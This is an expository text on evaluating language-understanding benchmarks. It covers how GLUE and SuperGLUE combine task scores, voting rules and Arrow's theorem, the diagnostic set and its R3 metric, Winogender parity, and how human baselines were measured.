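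Comparing two systems on the same questions can be more precise, because only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose one system gets six WSC examples right that the other gets wrong, and the reverse happens three times. The first leads by 2.1 points, and the standard error of that lead is also about 2.1 points. Calculating this error requires each system's individual answers, which a table of scores doesn't provide.

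Fine-tuning the same model again with a different random starting point can also change its score, and none of these figures include that variation.

### Geometric and harmonic means

Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, argued that the arithmetic mean is the wrong way to combine such different metrics. They tried two alternatives, for n scores x₁ to xₙ:

- geometric mean = the nth root of x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ
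- harmonic mean = n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ)

A very low score lowers the geometric and harmonic means more than it lowers the ordinary average. Ranking by either mean moved the human baseline from third place to first on SuperGLUE and from 16th to first on GLUE. Shavrina and Malykh concluded that no system had yet reached the human level on SuperGLUE.

The SuperGLUE result instead comes from the two diagnostic sets, which their means include and the official average leaves out. DeBERTa scored well below people on one of these, 66.7 to 76.6. With all ten scores included, people lead even under the ordinary average, 89.4 to 88.3.

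| SuperGLUE, eight scored tasks | DeBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90.3 | 89.8 |
| Geometric mean | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| Harmonic mean | 89.5 | 88.3 |

On the eight scored tasks, the alternative averages widen DeBERTa's lead because the human scores vary more, from 66.85 on MultiRC to 100 on COPA and WSC.

The geometric mean has the advantage that multiplying all the scores on a task by the same number doesn't change the order of the systems, so it doesn't matter if one metric has a larger scale than another. But it depends heavily on where each metric's zero is. Two GLUE baselines scored 0.0 on CoLA, so their geometric mean is 0 however well they did on the other eight tasks. For the two systems compared above, the geometric mean turns a gap of 0.3 points into one of 7, almost entirely because of GenSen's low CoLA score. The Matthews correlation can also be negative, and then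 neither alternative makes sense, as Shavrina and Malykh acknowledge.

The ordinary average of accuracies is the chance of a right answer if someone picks a task at random and then a random question from that task. The average no longer has this clear meaning when it also includes correlations or F1 scores.

### Ranking the systems on each task

Another way to avoid mismatched scales is to rank the systems on each task and ignore their scores. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, recommend the Kemeny consensus, the overall ranking that disagrees with the task rankings on as few pairs of systems as possible. Computing it can take too long when there are many systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks.

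They illustrate the problem with an invented example, in which lower scores are better and the ranks are in brackets.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.3 (3rd) | 0.1 (2nd) | 0.0 (1st) |
| Task 2 | 5 (3rd) | 4 (2nd) | 3 (1st) |
| Task 3 | 10 (1st) | 13 (2nd) | 15 (3rd) |
| Task 4 | 0.02 (2nd) | 0.01 (1st) | 0.03 (3rd) |
| Task 5 | 1.0 (1st) | 2.2 (3rd) | 2.0 (2nd) |
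| Task 6 | 0.4 (3rd) | 0.3 (2nd) | 0.2 (1st) |
| Sum of scores | 16.72 | 19.61 | 20.23 |
| Sum of ranks | 13 | 12 | 11 |

System A has the best total because task 3 is scored on a much larger scale than the others. Adding the ranks instead of the scores puts C first and A last.

In simulations with 20 systems and 20 tasks, Colombo and colleagues reversed the true order of the systems on some tasks. Reversing between 2 and 5 tasks was enough to ruin the ranking by average score, while their most robust ranking method withstood the reversal of about half the tasks. The comparison is somewhat biased against the average because, in most of the simulations, the reversed tasks also had a wider spread of scores than the normal ones, which gave them extra weight in an average but not in a ranking.

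In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) applied several voting rules to the real leaderboards. They treated each task as a voter and each system as a candidate, and included humans as another candidate.

| Rule | How a system does well | First on SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | It outranks many systems, added up over all tasks | Same as the ordinary average |
| Plurality | It comes first on many tasks | People |
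| Dowdall | It collects points of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on for its place on each task | People |
| Copeland | It beats more systems than it loses to, where beating means winning more tasks | People |
| Minimax | Its worst defeat by any other system is mild | People and a system called ERNIE, tied |

On GLUE, all five rules kept the same winner as the average, although the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. The Borda count, which Colombo and colleagues chose, and the geometric mean kept the same top three as the average on both suites. The geometric mean also kept the same top seven.

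People did better than DeBERTa on five of the eight SuperGLUE tasks (CB, COPA, RTE, WiC and WSC), but DeBERTa has the higher average score. It did better on the other three tasks, including MultiRC by 9.1 points. Without MultiRC, people would have the higher average, 93.1 to 92.3. The human score for MultiRC comes from only part of the test set.

The vote uses only ranks, which solves the problem of scale but discards the size of every difference, even when it is too small to mean anything. People won RTE by 0.4 points, or about one question out of 300, and that win counts as much as DeBERTa's 9.1-point win on MultiRC. If one or two RTE answers had gone the other way, the vote would have been tied.

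### Changing the set of tasks

A suite's makers also influence the winner when they choose its tasks. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models by their average score on every possible subset of the SuperGLUE tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks out of eight produced six different winners. The top three models, in order, were different for almost 60 of the 70 subsets.

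Most of the models were variants of one design that differed in details such as the activation function. Many of them probably had similar scores, so small differences, including random ones, could decide their order. The result is good evidence that SuperGLUE can't reliably pick the best of 55 similar models, but it doesn't show that a different choice of tasks would put a weak model above a much stronger one.

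Rofin and colleagues studied the same issue by looking for task weights that would let a system beat or match every other system in head-to-head comparisons. They found such weights for 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE. For T5, giving half the weight to BoolQ and half to exact match on MultiRC is enough.

### Why no voting rule is perfect

Benchmark makers who adopt a voting rule run into a result that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate it for benchmarks. Suppose a rule turns the task rankings of three or more models into one overall ranking. It would be reasonable to want four things:

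- If every task ranks model A above model B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single task always decides the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order A and B, and not on other models.
- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all four. Suppose three tasks rank the models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A beats B on two tasks out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so a majority vote on each pair produces a cycle. Breaking the cycle requires more information, such as how many models rank between A and B on each task, but that number can change when a model is added or removed.

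Many newer benchmarks rank models by mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged across all tasks. An example with five tasks shows how adding a model can change the order of the others.

| Tasks | Order before C joins | Order after C joins |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A, B | A, B, C |
| 4 and 5 | B, A | B, C, A |

Before C joins, A has three wins and B has two. C is worse than B on every task, and adding it brings A to six wins and B to seven. B therefore takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

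To measure how often this happens, Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems, added the others one by one, and counted how often the order of the first two changed. Under the Borda count, it changed about 8 times per run on GLUE and 5 times on SuperGLUE. Under Copeland's rule, it changed about 3 times on GLUE and once on SuperGLUE. It never changed under the ordinary average, because adding a system doesn't affect the other systems' averages.

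Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to ordinary averages, because they use the size of each score as well as the order. But averages have a related weakness: noise in the labels can change the overall ranking even if it doesn't change the expected order of systems on any task. Replacing some of a task's correct labels with random ones would shrink the gaps between systems on that task, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. Zhang and Hardt measured this weakness by searching for the mixture of noise across tasks that would change the overall ranking most.

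| Suite | Systems | Disagreement between tasks (0 to 1) | Pairs of systems that swap | Largest move by one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 87 | 0.16 | 11% | About 62 places |
| SuperGLUE | 28 | 0.13 | 12% | About 9 places |

These effects come from an extreme search, in which noise could replace 99% of a task's labels. A reasonable change in weights would have a much smaller effect. Among the seven benchmarks tested that rank systems by average score, those whose tasks ranked systems more differently also had overall rankings that were easier to change. The correlation between the disagreement across tasks and the share of system pairs that swapped places was 0.96.

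Some such trade-off is unavoidable. If every task ranked the systems in the same order, the choice of weights couldn't change the overall ranking, but the extra tasks would add nothing to it. GLUE and SuperGLUE come close to this. Systems that do well on one task usually do well on the others, so the overall rankings are fairly stable but show little about separate skills. Dehghani and colleagues probably found more instability on SuperGLUE because they compared models of similar strength, while a public leaderboard mixes weak systems with strong ones.

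### Follow-ups from 2026

Arrow's fourth condition is demanding, since real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns that rule out circular majorities. In one such pattern, all the models can be placed on a single line, for example from small to large, so that each ranking peaks at one model and falls in both directions away from it. With an odd number of such rankings and no ties, a majority vote on each pair of models always gives a consistent order, and the result for any pair doesn't depend on the other models.

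They tested this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. The voters were different metrics for the same subject, not different tasks. Three versions of accuracy gave a consistent majority order in every case. One version of accuracy combined with two measures of efficiency did so in 81% of cases. The same idea applies to tasks, and a leaderboard can easily be checked for circles before using a majority vote. SuperGLUE would need this check, because Rofin and colleagues found that no system on it beat all the others head to head.

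In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) asked how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to make it rank first overall. They assumed that the training would put the model first on those tasks and leave results on the other tasks unchanged. The table gives this number for the median model.

| Rule | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
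|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 13 | 16 |
| Mean win rate | 22 | 44.5 |

With an ordinary average, large gains on some tasks can make up for poor scores on the rest. The mean win rate limits this, because a model can do no better than first place on any task and still ranks below many others on the tasks left out of its training. Training on one task often helps with similar ones, so a developer might need to train on fewer tasks than these figures suggest.

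The question takes a different form for GLUE and SuperGLUE, where developers are supposed to train on every task's training set and only the test answers are off limits. For suites that test models by prompting, the mean win rate is much harder to rig than the average, but it can reverse the order of two unchanged models when a new model is added.

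## Building a diagnostic set that covers named phenomena

A system that ignores the word "not" could still get a high GLUE average, because negation decides only some of the answers. Wang and colleagues gave GLUE a diagnostic set of 1,100 inference examples to expose such weaknesses, and tagged each example with the linguistic phenomena it demonstrates. The GLUE website shows the results beside the task scores but leaves them out of the average.

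Like the bAbI tasks, the diagnostic set is designed to separate skills that other tests mix together. But it uses edited versions of real sentences and has no training set. Each system is tested with its MNLI classifier, so the test partly measures whether what the classifier learned from MNLI carries over to unusual sentences.

### Choosing the phenomena

Wang and colleagues began with a list of phenomena based roughly on FraCaS, a 1996 suite that tested linguistic theories with a minimal, uniform set of examples. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) describes FraCaS as systematic in its coverage but too small to support general conclusions. GLUE's list has 33 phenomena in four groups.

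| Group | Phenomena | Examples | One phenomenon in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics (word meaning) | 7 | 368 | Factivity: "I did not recognize that X" entails X, but "I believe that X" does not |
| Predicate-argument structure (how the parts of a sentence fit together) | 12 | 424 | Core arguments: "Jake broke the vase" entails "The vase broke" but not "Jake broke" |
| Logic | 12 | 364 | Time: "Mary left before John entered" entails "John entered after Mary left" |
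| Knowledge | 2 | 284 | World knowledge: amazing hikes around Mt. Fuji are hikes in Japan, not Nepal |

The examples in the table add up to 1,440 because some belong to more than one group.

Wang and colleagues did not base this list on a single linguistic theory, and they accept that others might divide the phenomena differently. For example, they treat whether "most" implies "many" as a question of word meaning, but what follows from "all parakeets have two wings" as a question of logic. A system's score for a group therefore depends partly on which phenomena they chose to put in it.

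### From a real sentence to two labelled examples

For each example, Wang and colleagues looked for a sentence they could easily adapt to show a chosen phenomenon, drawing on news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers. They edited it as little as possible to produce a pair of sentences. Then they labelled the pair twice, once with each sentence as the premise, and added the tags. Where they could, they made several pairs with different labels from the same source sentence.

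One pair in the set consists of these sentences:

- A: "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying."
- B: "I have never seen a hummingbird."

Sentence A means that every hummingbird the speaker has seen was flying. The speaker may have seen hundreds or none, so A neither entails nor contradicts B, and the label is "neutral". In the other direction, someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one that wasn't flying, so B entails A. The pair has two tags, quantifiers and double negation.

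Labelling both directions makes the pair harder to get right by accident. The two sentences share the same words in either order, so a system that only measures overlap gives the same answer twice and gets at most one right. A system that has learned that a sentence usually stays true when you remove some of its words gets both wrong. That rule works for "I saw a small hummingbird", but here it wrongly predicts entailment from A to B and gives no reason to expect the entailment from B to A.

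### Checking for giveaways in the hypothesis

In datasets written by crowdworkers, a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Wang and colleagues checked the diagnostic set for this problem with two simple classifiers given only the hypothesis. One was trained on MNLI and the other on SNLI, an earlier inference dataset of about 550,000 examples. The SNLI classifier was right 32.7% of the time and the MNLI classifier 36.4%. Random guessing among the three labels would get 33.3%, and always answering "entailed" would get 42%.

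The check shows that the giveaways in those two datasets don't work on the diagnostic set. But the check can't detect shortcuts that depend on comparing the two sentences, such as word overlap. The minimal edits help here because they give almost every pair high overlap, so overlap doesn't help to tell the entailed pairs from the others. A later dataset called HANS tests directly for reliance on word overlap.

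### Scoring three unequal labels

The labels are 42% entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction. Because they are unequal, Wang and colleagues score the set with R3, which extends the Matthews correlation to three labels:

R3 = (s × c − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((s² − Σ pₖ²) × (s² − Σ tₖ²))

Here s is the number of examples and c is the number the system gets right. For each label k, tₖ is the number of examples whose correct label is k, and pₖ is the number of examples the system labels k. The sums run over the three labels.

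Suppose 100 examples have the same mix of labels as the diagnostic set, with 42 "entailed", 35 "neutral" and 23 "contradiction". A system labels 60 of them "entailed", 25 "neutral" and 15 "contradiction", and gets 50 right. Multiplying the predicted and true counts for each label and adding the results gives 60 × 42 + 25 × 35 + 15 × 23 = 3,740, so the numerator is 100 × 50 − 3,740 = 1,260. The denominator is about 5,998, which gives an R3 of 0.21. As with the Matthews correlation, always choosing the same label scores 0.

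If a system happens to use each label as often as it is correct, the formula becomes much simpler:

R3 = (accuracy − 0.352) / 0.648

This gives a rough way to translate the published scores, which are usually multiplied by 100.

| | R3 × 100 | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best baseline, 2018 | 28 | 53% |
| Leading GLUE systems, July 2019 | 42 | 62% |
| Six language researchers, on 100 of the examples | 80 | 87% |

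By July 2019, the best GLUE average had passed the estimated human average, but the diagnostic score was still about half the human score. The human estimate for GLUE came from non-experts, while the one for the diagnostic set came from researchers. Expertise probably explains little of the gap, because crowdworkers with some practice later did nearly as well as the researchers on a simplified version of the set.

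### Strengths and weaknesses of the first systems

The table compares three of the 2018 baselines on six phenomena. The basic network has no pretraining beyond single words, and the system in the second column adds ELMo and attention to it. GenSen, a pretrained sentence encoder, had almost the same GLUE average as the second system.

| R3 × 100 | Basic network | With ELMo and attention | GenSen |
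|---|---|---|---|
| Whole diagnostic set | 21 | 28 | 20 |
| Universal quantification ("all") | 70 | 85 | 78 |
| Morphological negation ("agree", "disagree") | 53 | 20 | 57 |
| Double negation | 4 | 42 | 2 |
| Coreference | 21 | 33 | 21 |
| Restrictivity | −15 | −26 | −15 |
| Downward monotonicity | 12 | −3 | 12 |

The second system has the best overall score but the worst scores on three of these phenomena. ELMo apparently helped with double negation. Wang and colleagues' results allow four comparisons of models with and without ELMo, covering each combination of attention or no attention and multi-task training or none. Adding ELMo raised the double negation score in all four, although the gain ranged from 10 to 38 points.

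The high scores on universal quantification, the category where systems did best, are less impressive than they look. Although experts wrote the set to discourage shortcuts, Wang and colleagues read the examples and found that a cue such as the word "all" was often enough to get the right answer. A system could learn to answer "entailed" when "all" is in the premise and "neutral" when it is in the hypothesis, without working out what the sentence claims.

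### When removing words reverses the answer

Restrictivity and downward monotonicity both concern whether a sentence stays true when you remove some words or replace a term with a more general one. The answer depends on the rest of the sentence, as these examples from Wang and colleagues' descriptions show.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have a pet squirrel. | I have a pet. | Yes | Upward monotone: the claim holds for any wider group |
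| I have no pet squirrels. | I have no pets. | No | Downward monotone: the claim holds only for narrower groups |
| I got rid of all those pesky bedbugs. | I got rid of all those bedbugs. | Yes | "Pesky" only comments on the bedbugs |
| I finished all of my homework due today. | I finished all of my homework. | No | "Due today" restricts which homework |
| Temperature and snow consistency must be just right. | Temperature must be just right. | Yes | Both halves of an "and" are true |
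| Life is either a daring adventure or nothing at all. | Life is a daring adventure. | No | Only one half of an "or" has to be true |

A system that treats removing words as a sign of entailment gets the "yes" rows right and the "no" rows wrong. It also fails when the "no" rows are reversed. "I have no pets" entails "I have no pet squirrels", but the second sentence adds a word, so the system's rule gives no basis for answering "entailed".

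Another pair in the diagnostic set replaces a word instead of removing one. The premise is that a company has not set the timing of a meeting, and the hypothesis is that it has not considered the timing. Setting a time involves considering it, so the premise would entail the hypothesis if neither sentence were negated. The negation reverses this, so the hypothesis entails the premise, because a company that hasn't considered the timing can't have set it. A system that relates the two verbs correctly but ignores the negation gets both directions wrong.

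For this reason, a score below zero can be more informative than a score of zero. A score of zero means the system's answers have no relation to the right ones, while a system that scores below zero may have learned a real regularity and applied it where it is reversed. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in the predictions on downward-monotone examples, and they report that systems with attention tended to struggle most. The scores alone are weak evidence that attention was to blame, because across six pairs of otherwise similar networks, adding attention lowered the score twice, raised it once and made no difference three times.

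By July 2019, systems had improved on double negation. Restrictivity remained hard, and Wang and colleagues described disjunction and downward monotonicity as "even adversarial", with some scores near or below chance. The last three all involve cases where removing words gives the wrong answer, so a single faulty heuristic may explain much of what look like separate weaknesses.

### Better averages, worse diagnostics

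GLUE was built in the hope that training one model on all the tasks would produce more general language skills. It tested this by training six versions of its network on each task separately and then on all the tasks together. In each cell, the score for separate training comes first. CoVe is an encoder pretrained on translation, and the MNLI column gives accuracy on familiar genres.

| Version | GLUE average | MNLI | Diagnostic set |
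|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 63.9 → 64.2 | 70.3 → 65.4 | 21 → 20 |
| ELMo | 66.4 → 67.7 | 72.9 → 70.3 | 20 → 21 |
| CoVe | 64.0 → 62.9 | 64.5 → 65.4 | 21 → 18 |
| Attention | 63.9 → 65.6 | 74.2 → 67.6 | 25 → 18 |
| Attention, ELMo | 66.5 → 70.0 | 76.9 → 74.1 | 28 → 22 |
| Attention, CoVe | 63.2 → 63.1 | 71.6 → 68.1 | 24 → 18 |

Training on all the tasks together raised the GLUE average for four versions but lowered the diagnostic score for five. With 1,100 examples, these diagnostic scores vary by about 2 points either way by chance, so the one-point changes are too small to interpret. The drops of 6 and 7 points probably reflect a real loss.

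Only the MNLI classifier answers the diagnostic examples, and MNLI accuracy also fell in five of the six versions, so the lower diagnostic scores do not show that joint training damaged the networks' grasp of English in general. Wang and colleagues suggest that the other tasks interfered with MNLI during training. A better method of combining the tasks might have avoided this.

Scores also changed differently across the four groups of phenomena. Lexical semantics scores fell in five of the six versions, by as much as 13 points, while knowledge scores rose in all six, by 1 to 9 points. The networks may have learned something about the world from the other tasks that they did not learn from MNLI alone. But all six versions were tested on the same questions, so their results are not independent evidence.

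### How much a score for one phenomenon can support

The logic group has 364 examples for 12 phenomena, or about 30 each if every example had a single tag from the group. With 30 examples, chance moves accuracy by about 9 points either way, which is roughly 14 points on the R3 scale. A difference of 10 or 15 points between two systems on one phenomenon is therefore weak evidence that either is better at it. The uncertainty is even larger than this because the two directions of a pair are not independent, and neither are pairs made from the same source sentence.

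The published scores show signs of these small samples. On restrictivity, eight of the 17 baselines have the same score, −15. Either few scores were possible, or the systems made the same mistakes.

Examples that need the same skill can also have different tags. The hummingbird pair depends on how "never" reverses entailment, which is a case of downward monotonicity, but the pair doesn't have that tag. Wang and colleagues explain that so many inferences depend on monotonicity that they did not always mark it. A system's score on downward monotonicity therefore covers only some of the examples that require it.

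Wang and colleagues advise comparing different systems on the same category rather than one system across categories. Their best baseline scored 35 on predicate-argument structure and 14 on knowledge, but this gap doesn't show that it understood sentence structure better than facts, because nothing ensures that the two groups are equally difficult. If the experts had chosen easier facts or more complicated sentences, the same system would have scored differently. The mix of labels also differs, with contradictions making up 14% of the predicate-argument examples and 32% of the knowledge examples.

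For the same reason, the overall score doesn't predict how well a system will work in practice. Double negation is much rarer in ordinary text than in a set designed to include it, so a system could fail every example of it and still be useful for most purposes. A system that passes them all could also fail on something the set doesn't cover.

### The two-label version in SuperGLUE

SuperGLUE kept the diagnostic set because it was still difficult for the best systems. But SuperGLUE does not include MNLI, so Wang and colleagues asked teams to use their RTE classifier instead of an MNLI one. RTE has only two labels, so SuperGLUE merges the diagnostic set's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "not entailed". The score is now the ordinary Matthews correlation.

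The simplified set no longer tests whether a system can tell a contradiction from a statement that might be true. The hummingbird pair still tests the same distinction because its labels were neutral and entailed. But when the premise is "The cat sat on the mat" and the hypothesis denies it, a system can now label the pair correctly without recognising the contradiction, as long as it doesn't answer "entailed".

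Crowdworkers who had practised on RTE examples reached 88% accuracy and a correlation of 77. BERT's correlation was 23 and BERT++'s was 38. Both started from the same pretrained model, but BERT++ also trained on MNLI before RTE. The 15-point gain from these extra inference examples suggests that much of BERT's low score came from RTE's small training set. The diagnostic set can show that a particular classifier mishandles a phenomenon, but not that its pretrained model could never learn to handle it.

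### Winogender and the parity score

SuperGLUE's other diagnostic, Winogender, measures whether a system links pronouns to occupations according to gender. Each premise contains a male or female pronoun, and each hypothesis names a person the pronoun might refer to. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the pronoun's gender.

For example, the premise might be "The engineer told the client that she would repair the pump" and the hypothesis "The engineer would repair the pump." The right answer is "entailed", whether the pronoun is "she" or "he". If a system changes its answer, the pronoun's gender has affected how it interprets the sentence. The gender parity score is the percentage of pairs for which the system gives the same answer to both versions.

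A system can get a perfect parity score without reading anything. If half of the hypotheses are entailed, four imaginary systems would score as follows.

| System | Accuracy | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same answer | 50% | 100% |
| Flips a coin for each example | 50% | 50% |
| Follows the pronoun's gender and nothing else | 50% | 0% |
| Always resolves the pronoun correctly | 100% | 100% |

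Wang and colleagues warn that a high parity score is meaningless without high accuracy. BERT's parity was 97.8, but its accuracy was 51.7%, barely better than guessing.

Accuracy and parity together show how many of a system's errors fall in pairs where it answered the two versions differently. Exactly one answer in each such pair is wrong, so these errors, as a share of all examples, equal half the difference between 100% and the parity score. The next table applies this calculation to results in *Optimal Subarchitecture Extraction For BERT* (2020), which introduced Bort, a smaller network derived from BERT.

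| Model | Accuracy (%) | Parity (%) | All errors (%) | Errors in pairs with different answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.7 | 97.8 | 48.3 | 1.1 |
| Bort | 61.5 | 96.1 | 38.5 | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa | 78.1 | 91.0 | 21.9 | 4.5 |

RoBERTa has the lowest parity, but it makes less than half as many errors as BERT. About 20% of its errors depend on the pronoun's gender, compared with about 2% of BERT's. BERT had hardly learned to do the task, so gender could have little effect on its answers.

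Parity and accuracy can rise together. *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?* (2022) compared models of different sizes within the same families and found that the larger ones had both higher accuracy and higher parity on Winogender. In a separate experiment, where models filled in missing words, the larger ones showed more gender bias. So whether larger models appeared more biased depended on the test.

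*WinoGrande* (2019) measures whether a system's mistakes follow stereotypes or go against them, which parity also doesn't show. For female pronouns, it takes the system's accuracy when the pronoun refers to someone in a mostly female occupation and subtracts its accuracy when the occupation is mostly male. It does the reverse for male pronouns. If a system is right about 90% of female nurses and 70% of female engineers, the gap is 20 points. A large negative gap would mean the system is biased in the opposite direction. Like parity, a gap of zero is only reassuring if accuracy is high.

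A poor Winogender score is good evidence of bias, but a good score doesn't rule it out. The examples cover one kind of sentence and one kind of bias, and SuperGLUE's version has no non-binary pronouns or gender-neutral "they".

### A leaderboard winner with a score below zero

In October 2022, VEGA v2, a model from a team led by the Chinese company JD.com, took first place on SuperGLUE with an average of 91.3. It scored −0.4 on the two-label diagnostic set. The table combines leaderboard results reprinted in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) with the score of SuperGLUE's weakest trained baseline, which averages a text's word vectors and so ignores word order.

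| System | RTE | Two-label diagnostic | Winogender parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VEGA v2 | 96.0 | −0.4 | 100.0 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 93.5 | 72.3 | 96.1 |
| Turing NLR v5 | 94.1 | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 92.6 | 68.6 | 92.7 |
| PaLM 540B | 94.1 | 72.9 | 95.5 |
| People | 93.6 | 76.6 | 99.3 |
| Word-vector baseline | 49.7 | −0.4 | 100.0 |

These scores are very hard to take literally, because they would mean that the best system on RTE could not handle the phenomena that inference depends on. SuperGLUE teams are supposed to use the same classifier for RTE and the diagnostic set, and the four other systems, all with lower RTE scores, got between 67.8 and 72.9 on the diagnostic set.

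VEGA v2's scores on both diagnostics are identical to those of the word-vector baseline. An exact match would be unlikely even if VEGA v2 had been guessing, because the correlation from guessing on 1,100 examples varies by about 3 points either way. The team probably uploaded a placeholder or a copy of the baseline's answers. *Toward Efficient Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation via Self-Evolution* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes the system and its results on the eight scored tasks but doesn't mention the diagnostics, so this explanation is an inference.

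Because the diagnostics don't count towards the average, a team can submit meaningless answers without lowering its score, but those answers can mislead people who read the table later. Declerck and colleagues count six SuperGLUE tasks out of ten on which machines outperform people. Five are scored tasks. The sixth, Winogender, is included only because one system, VEGA v2, is above the human parity score. A program would also get VEGA v2's score of 100 by giving the same answer every time.

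The other four systems came within 4 to 9 points of people on the two-label diagnostic, a large advance on BERT++'s 38. But a single overall score doesn't show whether they learned to handle restrictivity or downward monotonicity, or gained their points on easier categories. These systems also date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Other ways to choose what to cover

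The GLUE team chose its phenomena from a list and wrote a few dozen examples of each. Later projects changed either the source of the list or how they tested the phenomena.

CheckList, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2020, borrows from software testing, as bAbI did. A tester lists capabilities, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three kinds of test for each. The first uses simple cases with known answers. The second makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing one person's name with another. The third makes a change that should push the answer in a known direction. Winogender's parity score works like the name test. Templates can produce hundreds of cases for each capability, which reduces the problem of small samples, but a model that mishandles one template may fail hundreds of nearly identical examples.

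TaxiNLI (2020) instead labels about 10,000 existing MNLI examples with the kinds of reasoning they require. The results show which kinds of reasoning lead to errors in MNLI itself, so they help explain the MNLI score that GLUE already reports. But a phenomenon that rarely occurs in MNLI gets few examples, however important it is. GLUE's diagnostic set avoids this problem by including examples written for each phenomenon on its list.

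Curriculum (2022) brings together datasets for 36 phenomena in the inference format. Its larger datasets for each phenomenon let researchers test whether a model can learn it from further training. If a model fails at first but succeeds after a few examples, its original training probably lacked such cases. If it still fails after many, the problem is in the model rather than its training data. GLUE's diagnostic set can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no training examples.

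Holmes (2024) examines a model's internal representations instead of its answers. Researchers train a small classifier to predict a linguistic property, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers the model computes while reading. This avoids penalising a model for misunderstanding instructions. However, a model may represent a distinction it never uses when answering questions, so Holmes can't replace a test of behaviour.

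Results from these suites are hard to combine because each divides language differently, and "negation" in one may cover different sentences from "negation" in another. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* asks in its subtitle why diagnostic benchmarks are not standardized. A shared list of phenomena would make models easier to compare across suites, but every suite would then miss whatever the list left out.

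## Measuring human performance for comparison

A model's score is easier to interpret beside the score of people who took the same test. The human average is 87.1 on GLUE and 89.8 on SuperGLUE. Both averages come mainly from paid online workers who had a little practice. The scores depend on how the researchers trained the workers and how they combined and marked their answers.

### Twenty practice examples and a vote of five

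Nangia and Bowman hired non-experts through an online work platform to measure human performance on GLUE. For each task, workers read short instructions and practised on 20 examples from the development set. Workers who got less than 65% right could not continue, but this was a weak filter because they could press a button to see the right answers and then change their own. Practice paid about $7.60 an hour and the main task about $17.

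The main task used 500 random test examples, or 145 for WNLI. Five workers answered each one, and the majority answer counted as the human answer. For STS-B, Nangia and Bowman averaged the five grades instead. About 2% of the MNLI examples ended in a tie, and they settled these by taking the more common label in the development set.

People averaged 87.1, BERT 80.5 and MT-DNN 83.9. People beat both systems on six tasks and lost to both on three.

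| Task | People | BERT | BERT's training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (accuracy, F1) | 80.8, 86.3 | 85.4, 89.3 | 3,700 |
| QQP (accuracy, F1) | 80.4, 59.5 | 89.3, 72.1 | 364,000 |
| QNLI (accuracy) | 91.2 | 92.7 | 108,000 |

A vote of five usually does better than one person. If each worker independently gets a two-way question right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time:

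0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

Workers tend to make mistakes on the same examples, so voting improves their score less than it would if their errors were independent. Still, the human score of 87.1 comes from the combined votes of a small group, and a typical member would probably score lower alone.

### Why people lost on repeated questions

People scored 12.6 F1 points below BERT at deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, even though the task sounds easy. Some of the development examples that Nangia and Bowman print, shortened or slightly reworded here, suggest why people did worse.

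| Question 1 | Question 2 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| How do you get ready for a job interview? | How do I get ready for my first job interview? | Same |
| Which European countries offer Indians mostly free university education? | Which countries offer Indian students free education? | Different |
| Which resorts in Goa are good and affordable? | Which beach resorts in Goa are affordable and safe? | Same |
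| How do you know if you're in love? | How do you know if you're in love or just attracted to someone? | Same |

The questions in each pair differ in a detail or two, but only the university pair is labelled as different. A careful reader could easily get the last pair wrong, because its second question asks for a comparison that the first does not. Nangia and Bowman did not have the original annotators' instructions, and they found it hard to write short ones that matched the labels. Their workers had only those instructions and 20 examples, while BERT had 364,000 labelled pairs. BERT's lead on QQP is therefore good evidence that it had learned how the dataset was labelled, but poor evidence that it understood the questions better than people did.

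### Examples on which all five people agreed

To test this explanation, Nangia and Bowman scored people and BERT again on only the examples where all five workers gave the same answer. Workers may disagree because the instructions are vague or because the example is hard. BERT's large training sets should make up for vague instructions but not for hard examples. If vague instructions were lowering the human scores, those scores should rise more than BERT's when only the unanimous examples are counted.

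The human score rose from 87.1 to 93.7 and BERT's from 80.5 to 83.5, so the human lead grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Human scores overtook BERT's on MRPC and QNLI, and BERT's F1 lead on QQP shrank from 12.6 points to 3.9.

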